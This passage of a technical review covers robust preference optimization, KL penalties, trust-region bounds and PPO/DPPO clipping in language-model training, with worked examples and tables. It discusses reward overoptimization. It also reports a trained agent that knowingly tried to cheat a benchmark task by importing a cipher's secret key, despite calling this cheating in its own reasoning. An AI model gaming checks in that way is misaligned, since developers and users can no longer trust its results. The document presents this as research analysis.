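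The paper also proves that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to normalization, the error in the learned parameters relative to the ideal robust policy shrinks as n^(−1/4). The rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. It is not known whether a better analysis could improve the robust rate. The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, four features and parameter vectors of length at most 1, the 95% bound for the Wasserstein version rules nothing out until n reaches about 270,000, even with the best possible data.

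The proof assumes that every distribution in the ball is informative about every feature, which limits the radius. If only 10% of comparisons are informative about some feature, a KL ball of radius 0.11 nats includes a distribution with none of those comparisons.

In one experiment, GPT-2 models learned from preferences that weighted fear at 90% and anger at 10%, and their responses were then scored with increasing weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated further from it, while both robust versions stayed fairly level. This shift may have been inside the KL ball. Each emotion's score lies between 0 and 1, so if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the KL divergence between the Bradley–Terry probabilities under the training weights and under anger alone is at most 0.37 nats for any pair of responses. The ball's size depended on how far the losses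 had spread, so it may have been smaller than that.

Another experiment tested a much larger shift by training Llama models on preferences that ArmoRM, an open reward model, generated for prompts from a general dataset, then evaluating them on six standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing DPO with the KL version (τ = 0.01) raised the score from 62% to 75% on instruction following and from 3% to 22% on competition math, but lowered it from 44% to 36% on multistep reasoning. The guarantee does not explain the math gain, because a KL adversary can only reweight the training comparisons. With DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model also scored lower on math than the 1-billion-parameter model, which reached 8%. Robust training may therefore have mainly avoided damage done by DPO, but the experiment did not include a model without preference training, which could have confirmed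 this.

### Choosing what the adversary may change

The ambiguity set is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states, "The ambiguity set, not only its radius, defines the protected shift." If the set is a single ball around the whole dataset, the adversary may put all of the allowed shift into a kind of change that the developer does not expect.

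*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses three balls with separate radii, one for each of three adversaries. The first adversary changes the proportions of groups in the data, the second moves prompt embeddings, and the third changes preference labels. Jian and Yang prove that the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is now the size of the smallest group.

The label adversary has a simple effect. Let m be the DPO margin, which is β times the difference between the two responses' values of log(π/π0). The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and reversing the label raises it by exactly m. If the adversary may reverse each label with probability ρ, the worst-case loss for a positive margin is

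log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρm,

which is smallest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.1, training has no reason to push the margin beyond 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO always gains from a larger one. Doubt about labels therefore also limits movement away from the reference policy, though only loosely. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 lets the two responses' log-ratios differ by 22 nats.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against uncertainty in the labels. It argues that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, while more data is unlikely to settle what people prefer. This is a good reason to distrust labels, but developers don't control the prompts that users send later. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) instead applies KL and chi-squared balls to spans of tokens during policy updates.

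### Robust rewards, then robust policies

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* applies DRO to both stages of RLHF, mainly with total-variation balls. The first stage centers the ball on the preference data and trains the reward model on the worst-case reweighting of the comparisons. The second stage centers the ball on the training prompts and trains the policy with more weight on prompts where its penalized objective is low.

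Both stages reweight one batch at a time. A total-variation adversary of radius ρ moves a total weight of ρ from the easiest examples in the batch to the hardest one. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, the hardest example's weight rises from 6% to 26%, and the three easiest get none. With ρ = 1, the model learns only from the hardest example in each batch.

For linear reward models, the paper states that about 1/ε² steps on batches of about 1/ε² comparisons bring the worst-case loss within ε of the best attainable. This batch size does not depend on how rare the hardest comparisons are, so it cannot be enough in general. Suppose one comparison in a million contradicts otherwise identical ones. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary can raise the exception's share to 20%, so a robust reward model should be only 80% confident in the usual preference. But a batch of 1,000 almost never contains the exception,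 so training on such batches makes the model far more confident. A second theorem covers policy optimization by natural policy gradient, but the experiments used a reweighted form of PPO.

The table shows the percentage of response pairs that models with two billion parameters ranked correctly. A policy ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response a higher probability. RewardBench and MT-Bench are outside benchmarks, and the fourth column uses held-out data from the training source.

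| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | PPO policy, MT-Bench | DPO policy, training source | DPO policy, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

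For reward models, the best radius raised accuracy by 0.6 points, about the size of the statistical noise, and larger radii brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. For PPO, only ρ = 0.1 improved MT-Bench scores.

The DPO results are better, but they don't look like evidence of protection against a shift. A larger ball should reduce performance on the training distribution somewhat, yet accuracy there rose with every increase in ρ. Extra training on hard comparisons may have helped in general.

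The radii also have little bearing on the benchmarks. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) illustrates distribution shift with a deployment population that does not overlap the training population. No KL ball contains such a shift, and a total-variation ball contains it only at ρ = 1, where the reward models did worst. Even then, the batch adversary never introduces a new prompt. To the extent that benchmark prompts are unlike any in training, they lie outside the ball, and the gains measured on them come from ordinary generalization.

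### Regret instead of worst-case value

Wang and colleagues, whose PPO and GRPO runs showed overoptimization, center the ball on the proxy reward. They define the ball by a Wasserstein distance between reward distributions, but only the mean rewards matter. For a given prompt, the adversary can therefore change the proxy rewards of all possible responses by at most δ in total.

Standard DRO chooses the policy with the highest worst-case mean reward. The adversary does most harm by lowering the reward of the policy's likeliest response, so the worst-case mean is

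(mean proxy reward) − δ · (probability of the likeliest response).

This penalty is the same whether the likeliest response ranks first or last on the proxy. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, which is how much more reward the best policy for the adversary's reward would have earned. With r and π as the proxy reward and probability of each response, the worst-case regret is

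δ + (largest value of r − δπ over all responses) − (mean proxy reward).

Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Worst-case mean | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard DRO | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum regret | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

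Standard DRO protects against A being worse than it looks. But if A is really worth 5, the DRO policy earns 3.5 and has a regret of 1.5, more than the worst-case regret of always choosing A. The minimum-regret policy balances the risks of overestimating and underestimating A. Its regret is 0.75 whether the adversary raises A by 2, lowers A by 2 or raises B by 2.

The difference grows with the radius. At δ = 6, standard DRO chooses each of the three responses a third of the time, including C, the worst response by the proxy. The minimum-regret policy chooses A 56% of the time, B 39% and C 6%.

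Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the minimum-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy. Under that assumption, always choosing the proxy's top response does at least as well as either policy. The theorem therefore shows that minimizing regret is less pessimistic than DRO, but it doesn't show that minimizing regret protects against overoptimization. If the proxy wrongly ranks A above B, and their true rewards are 1 and 2, standard DRO earns 1.5 and minimum regret earns 1.25.

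They also derive a certificate for standard DRO across prompts. If the reward model's mean absolute error on its own training distribution is ε, the policy's mean true reward is at least its mean proxy reward minus Mε, where M bounds the ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of that distribution. Their main proxy was trained on responses sampled from the initial policy. Their best run peaked at a KL divergence of 32 nats from that policy, where M is at least e^32, or about 8 × 10^13, so the certificate would be useless for any realistic ε.

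Computing the minimum-regret policy exactly is infeasible because a language model has too many possible responses. The training method instead adds a bonus to the proxy reward. This bonus is largest for sampled responses that have a high proxy reward and a low probability relative to the rest of their group. The scaling assumes that all responses in a group are about equally probable, which is rarely true of long text.

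The table compares the methods in the overoptimization experiment. Peak gold reward is the largest improvement in the score given by the held-out (gold) reward model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, bonus shared among responses, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
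| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Standard DRO scored 0.79, much worse than using no robust method, which suggests that pessimism can do more harm than the overoptimization it is meant to prevent. The radius was too large for standard DRO, since the method reduces to GRPO at δ = 0 and a small enough radius would bring its score close to GRPO's 1.27. The regret method was also sensitive to its design, since its simpler version did worse than GRPO.

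The test favored the robust methods in one respect. Wang and colleagues based their first estimate of δ on the measured gap between the proxy and the gold model, and they also used the gold model to tune other settings, so the ball was designed around the error that the experiment tested. A developer would need human ratings to set δ this way. The evaluation prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The benefit depended on the proxy's quality too, since the methods performed similarly when the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs instead of 85.7%.

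### Whether a KL penalty is only a hedge

Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. The penalized policy still maximizes the same faulty proxy but stays closer to the reference policy. They call the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and consider it more natural to correct the reward first.

Like the KL penalty, the regret bonus does not repair the reward, because it adds no information about what people want. Both methods hedge against an adversary that picks from a set of possible rewards, although the KL penalty's adversary is implicit. How far the KL adversary can change a response's reward depends on how probable the response is under the reference policy, while the regret adversary can change the reward of a fluent answer and a random string by the same amount. With a large δ, the exact minimum-regret policy could therefore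 give substantial probability to gibberish. Training avoids this because it starts from a language model and scores only the responses that the policy samples.

The regret method also uses KL to set its radius δ, which in the best version grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. Wang and colleagues justify this with the same inequality that underlies the KL certificate, treating the unknown error under the initial policy as a constant.

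The experiments do not settle the dispute, because none of the runs had a KL penalty. If a penalty would have worked like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, GRPO with a penalty could at best have matched its peak of 1.27, and the regret method's peak of 1.43 is higher. But finding either peak requires a gold model. Without one, a developer has to choose the KL limit or the size of δ before knowing how wrong the proxy is.

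## Limits on each training step, and current practice

Many developers now limit how far each update moves the policy instead of penalizing its distance from the reference policy. A separate result, which predates language-model training, guarantees that a small enough update cannot lower the mean reward by more than a stated amount.

### The policy-improvement bound

Training samples responses from a policy πold and uses their rewards to compute a new policy π. The samples show which tokens worked well in texts that πold wrote, but π will write other texts. Kakade and Langford gave an exact formula for the difference in 2002. A token's advantage is the mean reward when πold continues after that token, minus the mean reward when πold also picks the token. If J is a policy's mean reward,

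J(π) − J(πold) equals the sum, over positions t, of the advantage of π's next token, averaged over the partial texts that π writes before t.

The surrogate L takes the same sum over texts generated by πold instead of π, so a developer can estimate it from existing samples. Kakade and Langford bounded the error of this substitution when π is a mixture of πold and another policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any π.

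The error grows with the square of the response's length. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1, the response has T tokens, and the total variation between the two next-token distributions is at most α after any text.

- Moving a probability of α changes the mean advantage at one position by at most α. It is zero for πold, so for π it lies between −α and α.
- We can pair the two policies' random choices so that they write the same token with probability at least 1 − α. By position t, their texts therefore differ with probability at most (t − 1)α.
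- Where the texts differ, the mean advantages differ by at most 2α.

The error at position t is then at most 2(t − 1)α², and adding up the positions gives

J(π) ≥ J(πold) + L − T(T − 1)α².

L is zero when π = πold, so maximizing L gives a value of at least zero. The mean reward can therefore fall by at most T(T − 1)α², and it must rise if L exceeds that amount. Schulman and colleagues studied endless tasks with a discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ)² replaces T². *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved the version for finite responses.

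For 1,000 tokens, the error term is 999,000α². It exceeds the whole range of the reward unless α is about 0.001 or less, which means no token's probability can change by more than 0.1 percentage points. If δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, Pinsker's inequality bounds the error term by T(T − 1)δ/2. The table gives this bound for 1,000 tokens, along with two others.

| Largest KL per token | Error, T² bound | Error, T^1.5 bound | Largest fall, from KL of whole response |
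|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 21 | 0.71 |
| 0.00001 | 5.0 | 0.21 | 0.071 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.050 | 0.0021 | 0.0071 |

The T^1.5 bound comes from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose constants are twice as large as those in the table because it bounds the advantages more loosely. The paper applies Pinsker's inequality to the whole text so far instead of adding up total variation token by token, so its bound on the chance that the texts differ grows with √t rather than t. Another bound in the paper grows only in proportion to T when the divergence is concentrated in a few places.

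These improvements are large, but the bounds are still too loose to be useful for long responses. In an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL of at most 0.0001 per token, the reward cannot exceed 1, but the classical error bound is 1,677 and the best new bounds are between 4.1 and 8.2. In the same example, the two policies' distributions over whole responses differ by at most 0.07 in total variation, so the mean reward cannot fall by more than 0.07 anyway.

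The last column of the table uses the same direct argument, which ignores L. It applies the square-root law to a reward between 0 and 1, with a response's total KL as the budget. This limits damage more tightly than the T² bound at every step size in the table. The trust-region bounds are needed only to guarantee an improvement, and not all of them can do so. Qi and colleagues also prove an error bound of 4ξS, where ξ is the largest absolute reward and S is the expected sum of the total variation at each token. They recommend it for long responses, but L can never exceed 2ξS, half this bound, so the bound cannot guarantee that an update helps.

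Another option is to treat the whole response as a single action, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does. The constant in its bound depends only on the range of the reward, and its KL is per response. Weighting each sampled response by π/πold gives an unbiased estimate of π's mean reward. But the weight for a 1,000-token response is a product of 1,000 token ratios, and it can vary so much that the estimate is mostly noise.

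Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty their theory recommends would make steps very small. Their algorithm instead limits the average KL over visited states, which they call a heuristic. Two later papers, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), proved worst-case bounds for average divergence, so limiting the average also has some theoretical support.

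### What a step limit leaves open

J is the mean of the reward used in training. If that reward is learned, the bound applies to the proxy, and the true reward can fall even in a run where every step improves the proxy. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized PPO runs followed this pattern. The bound also averages over training prompts and assumes exact advantages, but real training estimates advantages from samples.

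The bound also doesn't limit the total distance after many steps. The KL is roughly quadratic in small parameter changes, so while that approximation holds, N steps of k nats in the same direction reach about N²k nats from the start. For 1,000 steps of 0.001 nats, that is about 1,000 nats. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total is about 1 nat. The approximation usually fails before the KL reaches 1,000 nats, but it is exact for a normally distributed reward when each step moves the policy further along the family of KL-optimal policies.

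A KL penalty has the same weakness if it measures distance from the latest policy, as in the updates that *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β). After N rounds with a fixed reward, the policy is proportional to π0 · exp(Nr/β), which is the optimum for a reference penalty of strength β/N. In the Background's three-response example with β = 1, response C's probability is 40% after one round, 78% after two and 99.9997% after ten.

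### PPO clipping and DPPO

PPO and GRPO limit steps by clipping. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A be its estimated advantage. The objective averages

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces values outside the interval with the nearest endpoint and ε is typically about 0.2. If A is positive and ρ is already above 1 + ε, the token contributes no gradient. The same happens if A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. In every other case, the token contributes as usual.

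Clipping does not constrain divergence, because it stops a token from pushing its own probability ratio further outside the clipping range but doesn't pull the ratio back, and other tokens can keep moving the same probability through shared parameters. When the sampling and training policies start out identical, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large that step is. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also notes that clipping remains inactive when the learning rate is small enough, so the total drift depends on the number of updates.

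Clipping also tests only the sampled token. Total variation is half the mean of |ρ − 1| over all tokens, and Qi and colleagues point out that PPO estimates this average from a single token. In one of their examples, a token rises from 0.01% to 1%, so its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. In the other, a token falls from 99% to 80%, so its ratio is 0.81, which PPO permits for ε = 0.2, although 19% of the probability has moved.

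Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), drops a token's gradient if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. The first condition is the same as PPO's, and the second replaces PPO's limit on the ratio itself. Computing the full divergence over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is a lower bound on the total variation. For example, if the sampled token stays at 50% while the other half of the probability moves to different tokens, the estimate is zero but the true total variation is 0.5. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same in their experiments.

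Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's problem gets worse because one program generates responses quickly and another computes the updates. Small numerical differences between the programs give the same model slightly different probabilities in each, so the ratio for a rare token can be far from 1 even before any update. To study how this destabilizes training, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. Methods without a step limit collapsed even at very low learning rates. A method that measured its limit from recomputed probabilities, instead of those from the program that generated the text, also collapsed, while DPPO reached almost full reward. To find the cause, they took a method without a step limit and blocked only the updates that would further lower the probability of a token that had already lost at least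 0.5. This kept training stable, although such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total.

DPPO makes training more stable, but it is a poor safeguard against rare behavior. As *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains, it sets the same limit on the absolute change in every sampled token's probability, while PPO sets the same limit on every token's probability ratio. With a threshold of 0.1, a one-in-a-million token could rise to about 10% before DPPO blocked anything. If ratios really stayed below 1.2 at each update, the same token would need 64 updates to reach 10%. For rare events, the two limits differ in the same way as total variation and the ratio bound. Qi and colleagues see an advantage in limiting rare tokens less tightly, because many of them help the model explore, and removing clipping for tokens with probabilities below 10% made training more efficient.

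Neither method guarantees that the policy stays within the permitted distance. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO acts only after the policy has left the trust region. Li, Liu and colleagues add that dropping tokens from the loss leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so the conditions of the improvement bound still fail. They instead drop every response that contains a violation. This checks only sampled responses, but their bounds depend on the largest divergence after any text the policy could write.

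### Recipes without a reference penalty

In 2026, several prominent open models used no reference penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Mellum2 was also trained without it, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large open systems as having "converged on omitting this term". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted the penalty because two H100 processors did not have enough memory to hold both the policy and a reference model.

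The most informative report, *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), describes training open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to work in a computer terminal, using synthetic tasks with automatic checks. Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but led to lower reward than training without it, so the final recipe dropped the penalty (β = 0) and used DPPO with a threshold of 0.1. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 21% before training.

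One reason for dropping the penalty is the type of reward. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards, such as tests that a program must pass, are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. This is reasonable, but it depends on how good the checks are. When Ivison and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol review their original 14,601 tasks, it classified 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% as leaking the answer. They later repaired or removed these tasks. In a light check of the trained model's benchmark attempts, they also found two clear cases of attempted cheating, both unsuccessful. In one, the model imported a cipher's secret key instead of breaking the cipher, after calling this cheating in its own reasoning.

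The other reason is the length of agents' tasks. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues saw no instability with fewer than five turns but increasing instability after ten, and their tasks often took more than 20. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous training on long interactions, in which the model can change while an episode is still running. Lambert concludes that the main cause of failure is now drift from the policy that generated the samples, rather than drift from the initial model. GLM-5 and Kimi therefore discard tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs.

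A reference penalty would also give little formal protection in such long episodes. If an agent writes 30,000 tokens with a mean KL of 0.001 nats per token, the total is 30 nats, which places no limit on a behavior that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model. Keeping the total to 0.1 nats would require a mean of about 0.000003 nats per token.

The case for keeping the penalty is strongest when the reward is a learned model, because the policy can exploit that model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs with two learned reward models, keeps a frozen reference policy and adjusts β to target a KL of 0.1. Some projects with automatic checks keep one too, including *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), whose reward comes from formal verification. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a KL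 term on narrow training data greatly reduced harmful answers outside that data, which is another argument for the penalty.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without its KL term collapsed on tasks with a sparse final reward. That term measured distance from the policy that had generated the samples, so the result is evidence for a step penalty, not for a reference penalty. Qi and colleagues found that DPPO raised scores from a learned reward model faster and further than GRPO did, but this could also mean faster overoptimization. They tested one of the resulting models separately, and it had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

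### What lapses without the penalty

The bounds on rare behavior and mean reward apply to any policy with a known KL(π||π0), however it was trained, so a developer who drops the penalty but saves the reference policy can still estimate the divergence afterwards and use them. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 that logged its KL throughout, and the KL rose and then fluctuated as the reward climbed. Without the penalty, however, nothing in the objective keeps the KL small. Reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does, but this tendency does not bound the divergence.

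The KL certificate for the true reward weakens more. Its inequality still holds for every positive β, so a developer can choose β after training and subtract β times the measured KL from the proxy reward to get a lower bound. But training no longer maximizes that bound, which may be far below the reference policy's own reward.

Limits on each training step do not replace these bounds. Total variation can add up over steps, so 1,000 updates of 0.001 each can reach a total of 1, which allows any change in the model's output distribution. Ratio limits multiply, so 1,000 updates with a limit of 1.2 each allow a total ratio of about 10^79.

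### Errors in the measured KL

Keeping the penalty preserves the bounds only as far as the measured KL is accurate. The simplest estimate, the average of log(π/π0) over sampled responses, can be negative even though the true KL cannot. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* uses a common alternative,

π0/π − log(π0/π) − 1,

which is never negative and has the same mean when the samples come from π and π gives some probability to every token that π0 can produce.

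The alternative estimate can be badly wrong when training has made a token rare. Suppose a token's probability falls from 50% to 0.01%, and all other tokens rise in proportion. The true KL is 0.69 nats, but the alternative estimate is 0.19 whenever the sample lacks the rare token, as 99% of 100-token samples do. The missing 0.50 comes from the rare token, which contributes almost 5,000 when it appears. The simple log-ratio avoids this problem here because it gives 0.69 for every other token. Neither estimate detects a newly common behavior that is missing from the sample, and clipping the log-ratios can hide one that is in it.

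The penalty's strength also depends on where it enters the computation. If the developer subtracts the KL term from the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the division rescales the penalty too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that for a reward of 0 or 1 this multiplies the penalty's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The penalty's real strength therefore differs from the nominal β on every prompt, and a certificate that uses β does not describe the objective that training maximized.

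Adjusting β during training to reach a target KL removes the need to choose β in advance, but the adjustment is slow. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used changes β by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. If the policy finds an exploit, its KL can rise far above the target in the meantime. The target also has to apply to whole responses, since 0.1 nats per token allows 100 nats over 1,000 tokens.
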